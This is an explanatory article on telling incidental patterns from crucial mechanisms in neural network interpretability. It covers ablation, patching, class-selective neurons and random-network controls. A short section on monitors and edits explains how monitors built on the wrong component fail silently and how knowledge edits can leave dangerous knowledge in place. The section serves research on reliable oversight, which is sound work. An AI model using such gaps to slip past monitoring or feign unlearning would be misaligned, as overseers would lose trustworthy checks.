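# Incidental patterns mistaken for crucial mechanisms in machine learning interpretability, and how to tell them apart

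## What makes a pattern inside a neural network incidental rather than crucial?

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside neural networks, the mathematical structures behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI systems. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but they do not choose what it learns. Researchers therefore examine the trained network for regularities, such as a unit that responds only to pictures of cats, or a component that links each verb to its subject. Some of these regularities are crucial mechanisms, meaning parts or processes that the network relies on for a stated behaviour, on stated inputs, at a stated point in training. Others are incidental patterns, which are observable inside the network but do not have the function that researchers attributed to them.

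### Parts, training runs and claims

A network consists of layers, which process an input one after another. Each layer contains units, or neurons, and each neuron computes a number, its activation for that input, from the numbers it receives. The connections between neurons have weights, which set how strongly one neuron's activation counts towards the next neuron's. Most language models are transformers, an architecture that keeps a list of numbers for every position in a text. For each position, a transformer's attention heads each compute a set of shares that add up to one, then bring in information from the other positions in those proportions.

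A training run starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the network that researchers save during the run. *PolyPythias* (2025) presents a public collection of small language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses checkpoints from this collection at step 0, before any learning, and then at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, at widening intervals, up to about step 128,000.

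In its simplest form, an interpretability claim is that a particular component of a model plays a particular role in a particular behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a mechanism as the organisation of activations and transformations that together produce a behaviour, and a circuit as a subset of the network's components and connections that describes such a mechanism. "Produce" makes this definition causal, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a narrow sense of "mechanistic" that likewise requires a researcher to show what causes what. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of a model that continues the text ABABA with B, in which some attention heads search for an earlier A and others pick up whatever followed it. They also observe that many researchers now call any inspection of a network's insides mechanistic, whether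 or not it tests causes.

In *Position*, a paper on causal claims, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sorted 186 claims from 50 papers by the strength of their evidence and wording. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. For example, if a researcher can predict from a layer's activations whether a chatbot will refuse a request, this shows that the refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. Much of the gap between wording and evidence comes from verbs like "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

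### Two copies of one number

A very small network is enough to show the problem. It has one input $x$ and two hidden units, $a$ and $b$. The first layer copies $x$ into both units, and the output $y$ reads only the first:

$$a = x, \qquad b = x, \qquad y = 1\cdot a + 0\cdot b$$

For every input, $a$, $b$ and $y$ are equal, so both units correlate perfectly with the output. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, would recover $x$ from $b$ without error. More data would not help tell the units apart, because their activations are identical.

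Intervening on the units shows which one the output depends on. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average. With $x = 4$, setting $b$ to zero leaves the output at 4, while setting $a$ to zero changes it to 0. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the network produced on another input. If we replace $b$ with its value from $x = 7$, the output stays at 4; if we do the same to $a$, the output becomes 7. So $a$ is crucial and $b$ is incidental, although they hold exactly the same information.

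Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a similar network with three hidden units that hold $x$, 0 and $x$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first has no effect. The second unit is zero on every input, so an observer would overlook it, but setting it to any other value would change the output. They call such a direction dormant.

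The unit $b$ is incidental only to the output $y$. If the network had a second output computed from $b$, the unit would be crucial to that output. Whether $b$ is incidental also depends on the inputs. If the rule were $y = a + \max(0,\, b - 10)$, then $b$ would have no effect on $y$ for inputs up to 10, but it would add 2 at $x = 12$. The answer also depends on the stage of training, since the weight on $b$ may have been 1 early on and fallen to 0 later.

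Larger networks show all three kinds of dependence. *ApproxBrain* (2026) reports that, in a simulated walking circuit built on the wiring of a real nervous system, changing only the task changes which neurons are required. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts used in the experiment. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the study of training, reviews work finding that language models rely less on the attention heads that continue patterns such as ABABA later in training, once they have memorised a task in their weights.

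### Necessary and sufficient

Researchers usually replace "relies on" with two more exact terms, "necessary" and "sufficient". Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. In the two-unit network, $a$ is both and $b$ is neither, but components often have only one of the two properties. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. Each input to an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient to turn it on, whereas each input to an OR gate is sufficient but not necessary.

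The toy network can imitate both gates, for positive inputs, by taking the smaller or the larger of its two units:

| Output rule, with $x = 4$ | Output with $a$ at zero | Output with $b$ at zero | Output with both at zero | Status of the units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y = a$ | 0 | 4 | 0 | $a$ necessary and sufficient, $b$ neither |
| $y = \min(a, b)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | each necessary, neither sufficient |
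| $y = \max(a, b)$ | 4 | 4 | 0 | each sufficient, neither necessary |

The activations look the same in all three rows. The last row shows redundancy, where several components can each produce the same behaviour. Someone who removed one unit at a time would judge both units incidental and miss that the pair is crucial.

Necessity and sufficiency don't limit a circuit's size. As *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out, the whole model is trivially necessary and sufficient for everything it does, so a circuit explains something only if it is also small. A very small circuit can also mislead. In one of the *ApproxBrain* models, the input and output connections alone reproduced most of the response, so an almost empty circuit passed as sufficient.

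### Saphra's argument from biology

Naomi Saphra, then a postdoctoral researcher at New York University, gave the best-known statement of the problem in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay for the online magazine The Gradient. She criticises the habit of explaining a network from its final state alone. She recounts that Europeans for centuries saw a bird that fed a cuckoo chick as a generous host. Knowing how the cuckoo's habits evolved reveals that the cuckoo is tricking the bird, though the observed behaviour is the same in both accounts.

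Saphra writes that there is "no shortage of incidental observations construed as crucial" in interpretability. She calls such interpretations just-so stories, after the folk tales about how the leopard got its spots, because they assign a purpose to a trait without evidence of how it arose. Her examples are attention heads that follow grammar and neurons that respond to one class, and she asks how anyone knows that the network uses them.

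Saphra accepts that causal claims require interventions, like the one in the toy case, but she doubts that intervening on a finished network always settles whether a pattern is crucial. Researchers can often make only slight changes to particular units, and these may miss how the units interact. The change can also push the network into a state unlike any that occurred in training, where it may behave erratically for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. In *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, an interview in Quanta Magazine, she gives the example of a neuron whose removal ruins a model's French. The neuron may simply interact strongly with the rest of the network, in which case the damage is weak evidence that it has a specific role in French.

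Neither problem arises in a network with two units and one output, where we can see that $b$ is idle without knowing the network's history. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how entangled a real network's components are, which varies from case to case.

Evolutionary biology gives Saphra four ways to interpret a trait. A vestigial trait, like the human tailbone, was once useful but is no longer needed. She expects these in networks because a language model behaves much like a table of short word sequences early in training and picks up richer linguistic patterns only later, so structure from the simple phase may outlast its use. Her standard example is neurons that respond to a single class. A side effect, like the junk DNA that makes up most of the genome, never had a use. In a later essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra calls side effects "spandrels", a term from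 biology, and mentions the human chin as a proposed case.

The other two, dependencies and competition, are relations between traits. A complex eye can develop only after simple sensitivity to light. The later essay adds the example of webbing, which an animal uses for gliding before it can have wings. Similarly, a network may have needed a pattern in order to learn, even if that pattern does nothing in the finished network. Competing traits hold each other back. For example, an animal with a keen sense of smell relies less on its eyes, and its vision becomes less sharp. Likewise, a pattern in a trained network may be faint because a competing pattern took over its function.

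A vestigial component may still be necessary for a model's performance, and the grammar-following heads are a possible example. In models that learn by filling in blanked-out words, certain heads put most of their weight on, for example, the subject of the missing verb. Two papers found this independently in 2019, and one of them reported that removing these heads hurt the model more than removing others. Saphra describes how this could happen even if the heads no longer supply any grammar. The network may have developed a richer treatment of grammar after the old heads had become entangled with everything else, in subnetworks that generate noise and then cancel it. The heads would then be necessary for good performance but incidental to the function researchers attributed to them, so researchers who call a component crucial have to specify what function it serves.

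Saphra accepts that some claims about a network don't require studying its training, just as people knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before anyone knew about evolution. She says a finished network is enough to establish that a neuron activates in the presence of some property, or that some kind of information remains accessible. Both claims are modest, and neither implies that the network uses what the researcher found.

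### Patterns from the data, the architecture and the researcher

The four biological readings all concern what training did. Biderman, Saphra and colleagues ask more broadly which structures are surface patterns in the input data, which reflect the model's processing, and which are best attributed to the researchers' own minds.

The 2023 essay contains a good example of how training data can produce an incidental pattern, though Saphra uses it to discuss grammar. Researchers had claimed that language models have similar representations for words with a close grammatical link. In "My uncle drove me to a football match", "football" and "match" are closely linked, but "uncle" and "football" are not. "Football" and "match" also often appear together in ordinary text, so a network that tracked only which words appear together would have representations of them that were about as similar.

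The architecture can put a pattern in place as well. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total, so that, in the notation of Barez and colleagues, the numbers at layer $\ell$ are

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ represents the input word itself, and the two terms in the sum are the contributions of layer $k$'s attention heads and of its ordinary neurons. Unless some later component cancels $h_0$, it is still in the total twenty layers on. A probe that identifies the word at layer 20 may have found nothing more than the effect of repeated addition.

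Incidental patterns can also result from the researcher's choices about where to look and what counts as a finding. GPT-2 Small, a language model, has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons in each, or 36,864 in all. Comparing every neuron with 100 concepts gives nearly 3.7 million pairs. A match so close that it occurs by chance only once in 100,000 tries would still turn up about 37 times. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) makes the related criticism that cherry-picked results do not demonstrate an understanding of a neuron, and that some explanations are artefacts of human narrative.

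Even the idea that the neuron is the right thing to explain is a guess. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should treat it as a hypothesis, and cites neuroscience, where the mistake of taking it for granted has a longer history. Experimenters could still read the details of a task from the combined activity of many cells in the prefrontal cortex after excluding every cell that was selective on its own. The selective cells were real and easy to notice, but the information did not depend on them.

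### Monitors and edits on the wrong component

An incidental pattern can still be useful. In the two-unit network, $b$ is a good monitor of the output as long as the two copies agree. But if further training or an unfamiliar input changes $a$ and not $b$, the monitor will still show the old value after the output has changed, with no sign that anything is wrong. The failure is easier to notice when someone edits $b$ to change the output, because the output stays the same.

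Failures like this are common in practice. Barez and colleagues report that monitors and steering (adding a chosen direction to a network's activations to change its behaviour) can work well on familiar inputs but degrade substantially when the inputs shift. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that fail when someone rewords the question. Choosing the wrong component is only one possible explanation for these failures. Barez and colleagues stress that even a mechanism that passes causal tests may not give reliable control, partly because other components can compensate for a change.

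A successful edit can also be misleading. Other researchers had noticed that editing a stored fact often works whether or not the fact is stored in the edited weights. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the edit can change the answer by activating a dormant pathway, like the silent middle unit in their toy network. An engineer who tried to remove dangerous knowledge this way would see the desired answer on the test, but the original knowledge might still be in the network.

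## How were class-selective neurons found to be leftovers of early training?

Class-selective neurons, which respond to a single class, are Saphra's standard example of a vestigial trait. They are best known from image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed classes such as "bedroom" or "waterfall". Researchers first removed these neurons from finished networks, then trained networks to do without them, and finally varied when they intervened during training.

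Class-selective neurons attracted attention because they are easy to find and understand. A researcher picks a neuron and collects the pictures that activate it most. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) report in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that neurons in low layers usually respond to textures or shapes, and neurons in high layers to things like dog heads and bicycle wheels. It is natural to infer that the network uses its dog neurons to recognise dogs. There was also a precedent in neuroscience. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) note in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* that measuring the responses of single cells was long the standard way to study the brain and led to several Nobel Prizes.

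### The sentiment neuron

A well-known selective neuron comes from a language model described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The network was trained on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict each next character, and it stored a running summary of the text in 4,096 units. Its training included no sentiment labels, but one unit still tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, while a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. They also found that fixing the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews made most of them favourable or unfavourable, respectively.

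Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked whether the information was really concentrated in one place. They deleted the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs, trained a new classifier on the other units, and measured its accuracy (in %) on four collections of reviews:

| Units given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
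|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the neuron did not lower accuracy by even one point on any of the four collections, and accuracy rose slightly on the first. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on the first collection, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them outperformed the sentiment neuron.

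So the other units held plenty of information about sentiment. But Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model, so their result doesn't show how much the model relies on it to predict text. The reviews that Radford and colleagues generated show that the neuron can at least influence the output. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* finds that more recent language models represent sentiment mostly along a single direction, a weighted combination of many units, and confirms by intervention that this direction affects behaviour.

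### The selectivity index

A general test needed a measure of selectivity that works for any unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted one from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activation on all other classes. If a unit averages 6 on pictures of cats and 2 on everything else, its selectivity is $(6-2)/(6+2) = 0.5$. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

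The index does not measure how strongly a unit responds, so means of 0.06 and 0.02 would also give 0.5. It also understates the selectivity of units that pick out groups of classes. Suppose that, out of ten classes, a unit outputs 3 for each of five animals and 0 for each of five vehicles. The unit separates animals from vehicles perfectly, but $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is 12/9, or about 1.33, so the index is only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments with mutual information, which does capture this kind of selectivity, and got similar results.

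### Conflicting results from ablation

If a network relies on its selective units, removing them should hurt its performance more than removing other units. To test this, Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on new images. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors at every position of an image, they counted all the copies of one detector as one unit.

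Morcos and colleagues then computed the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it. It was 0.095 in a small network trained on handwritten digits. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes, removing selective units again did no more harm than removing others. They warned that trying to understand networks through highly selective units might be misleading.

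Zhou and colleagues replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.06. They agreed that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's overall importance, but found that it predicts well how much accuracy the worst-affected class loses when the unit is removed.

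Zhou and colleagues also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing ten units this way lowered accuracy on the class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units had almost no effect. This shows that accuracy on a class can depend on a handful of units. It is weaker evidence about selectivity, because they chose the units for the damage their removal caused rather than for their selectivity index.

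In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ranked neurons by a related measure of selectivity and removed them in groups, in that order. Their networks were simpler, with every neuron connected to all neurons in the next layer. When they ranked all of a network's neurons together, selectivity was a poor guide to importance, as Morcos and colleagues had found. But when they ranked the neurons within each layer separately, removing the most selective ones generally did the most harm.

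Amjad and colleagues explain the reversal by Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses across the combined groups. Suppose two neurons in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, respectively. Two neurons in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer the more selective neuron matters more, but across the whole network the more selective neurons matter less. Amjad and colleagues think real networks are similar, because neurons in late layers are selective but often have substitutes.

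This can't be the whole explanation, since Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately and still found a negative correlation in early layers. Another difference is batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relation between selectivity and importance in those of their own networks that used it.

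### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos argued that removing single neurons could never settle the dispute. One reason is that neurons can be redundant. In the last hidden layer of one of Amjad and colleagues' networks, 100 neurons were enough for full accuracy, but about 250 had to be removed to destroy the network's ability to classify, so removing any one would have shown almost nothing. The other reason is that ablation removes a neuron only after the network has trained with it, so the damage can't show whether the network needed to form selective neurons in the first place. Ablation also removes everything else the neuron does, along with its selectivity.

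They therefore changed the training itself. Training aims to reduce a number called the loss, which for a classifier measures how little probability it gives to the correct classes. Leavitt and Morcos added a term for selectivity:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \cdot \bar{S}$$

$\bar{S}$ is the mean selectivity index, averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. If $\alpha$ is −1 and the mean selectivity is 0.35, the extra term adds 0.35 to the loss, so training pushes selectivity down. A positive $\alpha$ pushes it up. The average excludes the output layer, which has to be selective because each of its units represents a class.

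Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10, all convolutional networks, with 20 seeds for every setting. With $\alpha = -1$, the mean selectivity of ResNet18 fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and its test accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. The network was still as accurate at a selectivity of 0.12 as without the penalty, and its accuracy fell steadily only below about 0.10. In ResNet20, reducing selectivity 2.5-fold did not lower accuracy, and reducing it about 20-fold lowered accuracy by two points. Cutting VGG16's selectivity to a fifth lowered its accuracy by half a point. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, and a large increase reduced ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%.

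A network might evade the penalty by hiding its selectivity in combinations of units. Take a unit $c$ that outputs 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and a unit $d$ that does the opposite. Each has a selectivity of 1. The network could instead store the mixtures

$$p = 2c + d, \qquad q = c + 2d$$

Each mixture has a selectivity of only $(2-1)/(2+1) = 1/3$, but nothing is lost, because $2p - q = 3c$.

Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether the penalty had only mixed the units. They first compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores such mixing. If the penalty had only mixed the units, a penalised network would resemble an ordinary one as closely as it resembles another penalised one. But penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, except in ResNet18 at the weakest penalty. Leavitt and Morcos also searched each layer for the most selective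 combination of units they could find. The selectivity of this combination fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had removed some selectivity altogether. It hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, however, which suggests that class information near the output survived in mixed form.

Meta AI's plain-language account of the work (2020) argued that if networks can recognise cats equally well without cat neurons, "we shouldn't try to understand DNNs [deep neural networks] by focusing on cat neurons". *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) similarly suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be misleading. But if networks don't need selective neurons, it is harder to explain why they learn them, and Meta AI's account left that question open.

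### A peak in the first epoch

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, studied class-selective neurons over the course of training. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images.

ResNet-50 has four successive blocks of layers. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch, mostly within the first fifth of that epoch. In the first three blocks, it fell quickly over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level. In the last block, it stayed high, at about 0.7.

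Ranadive and colleagues also removed growing numbers of units at different epochs, either in random order or starting with the most selective. In the first three blocks of the finished network, random removal hurt accuracy more. Removing selective units did more damage early in training than later, most clearly in the third block, while the damage from random removal hardly changed. Even in the early epochs, though, random removal did more harm, so the selective units were at no stage more important than a random sample of units.

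The main experiment applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three blocks, at a strength of $\alpha = -20$. Applying the penalty from the start made the network significantly less accurate throughout training. Starting it at epoch 5 left the network almost as accurate as one with no penalty. Starting at epoch 1, 2, 3 or 4 also did little harm, so only the first epoch seemed to matter. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that selective neurons in the early and middle layers are vestigial, and that their use was to help the network start learning.

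As a possible reason, they speculate that the network uses a crude class signal as a shortcut until it has learned something better. Early in training, the layers of a ResNet compute similar things, and connections that skip over layers can carry this signal from the early layers almost directly to the output. They support this explanation with their finding that the activations of early and late layers were much more alike in the first few epochs than afterwards. How the shortcut would help later learning is still unknown.

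The evidence that selectivity is useful early in training is weaker than the evidence that finished networks can do without much of it. At $\alpha = -20$, the penalty is very large. A mean selectivity of 0.35 would add 7 to the loss, while a network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of about 6.9. The penalty might therefore disrupt a new network in ways unrelated to selectivity. At $\alpha = -1$, the timing of the penalty's start made little difference, and pushing selectivity up in the first epochs was also harmful.

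The damage was also reversible. When Ranadive and colleagues switched the penalty off after four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20, but a network penalized for all 60 epochs of a longer run never did. The network seems to need some time without the penalty before it can tolerate one, but this time doesn't have to be the first epoch. In the smaller ResNet18 and ResNet34, selectivity peaked early only in the last two blocks, yet a strong penalty from the start still did harm.

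At least some researchers now accept that class-selective neurons are vestigial. Biderman and colleagues cite these neurons to argue that interpretability claims can mislead when nobody has studied how the structure arose. They write that selective neurons damaged performance, but this is too broad, because only one of Leavitt and Morcos's three networks, ResNet18, improved when selective neurons became rarer. Biderman and colleagues also call selectivity a side effect of training. In Saphra's terms, a side effect never had a use, but Ranadive and colleagues' results suggest that selectivity once did.

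### Where selective neurons still matter

The last layers are an exception. Throughout training, removing the most class-selective units from the final block of ResNet-50 hurt performance more than removing random units. This is expected so close to the output, where the network has to name a class. A cat neuron found there may well be something the network relies on to recognise cats.

Morcos and colleagues tested only selectivity for classes, not for simpler features of an image. Leavitt and Morcos cite an experiment in which removing units that respond to edges at a particular angle harmed accuracy more than removing units with little preference for any angle. All the training experiments used image classifiers, and Ranadive and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to language models. In language models, many researchers now look for features in directions that combine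 many neurons, or use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features out of many. A single neuron's class selectivity index is not evidence for or against such features.

Recent ablations have found other groups of neurons that do matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that neurons which behave alike in separately trained models matter more than others at every checkpoint. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) tests class selectivity in a general-purpose audio model. On a music collection, removing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected how well the model recognised particular genres, while removing random neurons had no effect. On recordings of emotional speech, removing random neurons had a smaller effect than removing class-specific neurons, and the effect was scattered across the classes. This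 fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that selective units matter to particular classes.

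## Would the pattern appear in an untrained network or on other data?

A researcher who finds a pattern in a trained network can repeat the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, as a control. If the pattern appears there too, the architecture or the data can produce it without any learning. The researcher can also keep the trained network and change the data, since a neuron that appears to represent one concept in one collection of text may appear to represent a different concept in another.

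### The dead salmon

In the best-known control of this kind, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, 2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They analysed the scan with the methods used for human subjects. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks, called voxels, and records a signal related to blood flow in each. In 16 of 8,064 voxels, the signal differed significantly between the photographs and the rest periods, and a cluster of these voxels lay inside the salmon's brain cavity.

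The mistake was to run thousands of tests without correcting for their number. A voxel counted as active if chance would produce such a large difference less than once in 1,000 times. Among 8,064 voxels of pure noise, about eight would pass. Sixteen voxels passed, which is more than expected, but the noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated, partly because researchers blur the images before the analysis, so false positives tend to come in clumps. Requiring active voxels to form groups of at least three therefore gave little protection.

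One standard correction limits the probability of even a single false positive in the whole scan. Its simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 0.05 becomes 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. The other standard correction limits the expected share of false positives among the reported voxels. Bennett and colleagues tried a correction of each type, and no active voxels remained, even when they relaxed the limit to 25%. Standard software already included such corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. In a full paper of the same title, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 brain-scan studies from the 2008 volume of one leading journal used no correction. At one conference poster session, 33 of 42 researchers had used none.

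In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system that lacks the relevant mechanism. They produced a simple example by correlating the activations of a randomised language model with the sentiment of film-review sentences. Some correlations were nominally significant, but they don't expect these to remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

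Randomised networks can also produce false findings that correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't remove. The salmon's active voxels were noise, because its brain had no connection to the photographs. But a randomised network does process its input. It turns the same word into the same numbers every time, and different words into different numbers, so regularities in a text can reappear in its activations. These regularities are real, and more data only makes them clearer. A researcher has to examine an untrained network to discover that training didn't produce them.

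### Saliency maps from random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues made this comparison for saliency maps, a popular way of explaining image classifiers. These maps mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the network's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods modify the gradient to get clearer pictures. Guided Backprop sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the layers. GradCAM makes a coarser map from the last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from Guided Backprop.

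Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in steps, from the output down, and recomputed the maps after each step. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so a map that explains how a properly trained network recognises new images should look different for this one.

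The gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed. In the weight test, their maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers were random. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained network. An edge detector outlines the bird in a photograph, and a viewer who expects the network to attend to the bird may mistake the outline for an explanation.

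Some other methods gave mixed results, and a model with two pixels shows why. Its output is $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, so its gradient is simply $(w_1, w_2)$. The method called gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. If the first pixel is black, with $x_1 = 0$, and the second has $x_2 = 5$, the maps are:

| Weights | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | (3, 2) | (0, 10) |
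| Random | (−1, −4) | (0, −20) |

In the last column, the black pixel is blank whatever the weights are. If a researcher rescales the maps and ignores the signs, as is common when displaying them, the two maps become identical. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same effect in a large network trained on ImageNet. After they had randomised several blocks of layers, the shape of a bird was still visible in the gradient × input map, even though the rank correlation with the original map, signs included, had fallen to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

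The architecture can also create a pattern in a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues showed that in a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on the layer's weights and on which nearby units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there. A different set is active at an edge, so edges tend to stand out even when the weights are random.

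Later researchers doubted that a failed test always reveals a fault in the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so trained and random networks may both respond mainly to it. Even a perfect method would then give similar maps. They designed tasks for which the maps ought to differ. In one, the pictures contained a digit and often a rectangle or circle. Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for a network trained to name digits, and the added shape for a network trained to identify shapes. In another, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct answer depended only on the espresso. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

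Yona and Greenfeld present example maps rather than measured similarities, but a few clear changes in the maps are enough to refute the idea that Guided Backprop ignores what a network has learned. They agree that nobody should use a method that is independent of the network. However, they suspect that most methods would pass a carefully designed test, so the test would be little help in choosing between them.

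Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the weight test to rank methods. Guided Backprop did worse than the plain gradient on that test, but better when they blurred the regions each method marked as important and measured how far the network's score fell. One reason for the conflict is that the weight test favors noisy maps. Two maps of random dots don't resemble each other, so a method that drew random dots would get an excellent score while explaining nothing.

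A faithful map may also change little because randomising the top of a network leaves the bottom intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a unit in the next layer when the weights are random. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomising a single layer may barely change the output, and then the map should barely change either.

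Binder and colleagues agree that a map should change when the network's behaviour does. They recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has an effect. Researchers still run it on new image classifiers, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder often has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to examine, so researchers have a language model read passages in which a feature is active and write a short description of the feature, such as "phrases related to economic development". To score the description, a language model reads passages with some words marked and uses the description to judge whether these are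 the words that activate the feature. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfect judgement gives 1. Researchers commonly treat a high average score as a sign that the autoencoder has found meaningful features.

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of public language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate autoencoders on the layers of each trained model and of three random versions:

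- the model at step 0, as it was before any training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place. These are the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word) when it enters the model.

They also needed a case where the scores should be bad. For this, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random numbers, so the same word never had the same embedding twice.

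In many settings, the random versions scored about as well as the trained model, while the model given noise as input scored close to chance. The random versions did relatively poorly in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Measures of how accurately the autoencoder reproduced the activations were often similar too. The description scores also did not distinguish a bad autoencoder from a better one. When Heap and colleagues trained an autoencoder with far fewer features on the one-billion-parameter model, it reproduced the activations clearly worse but had similar description scores.

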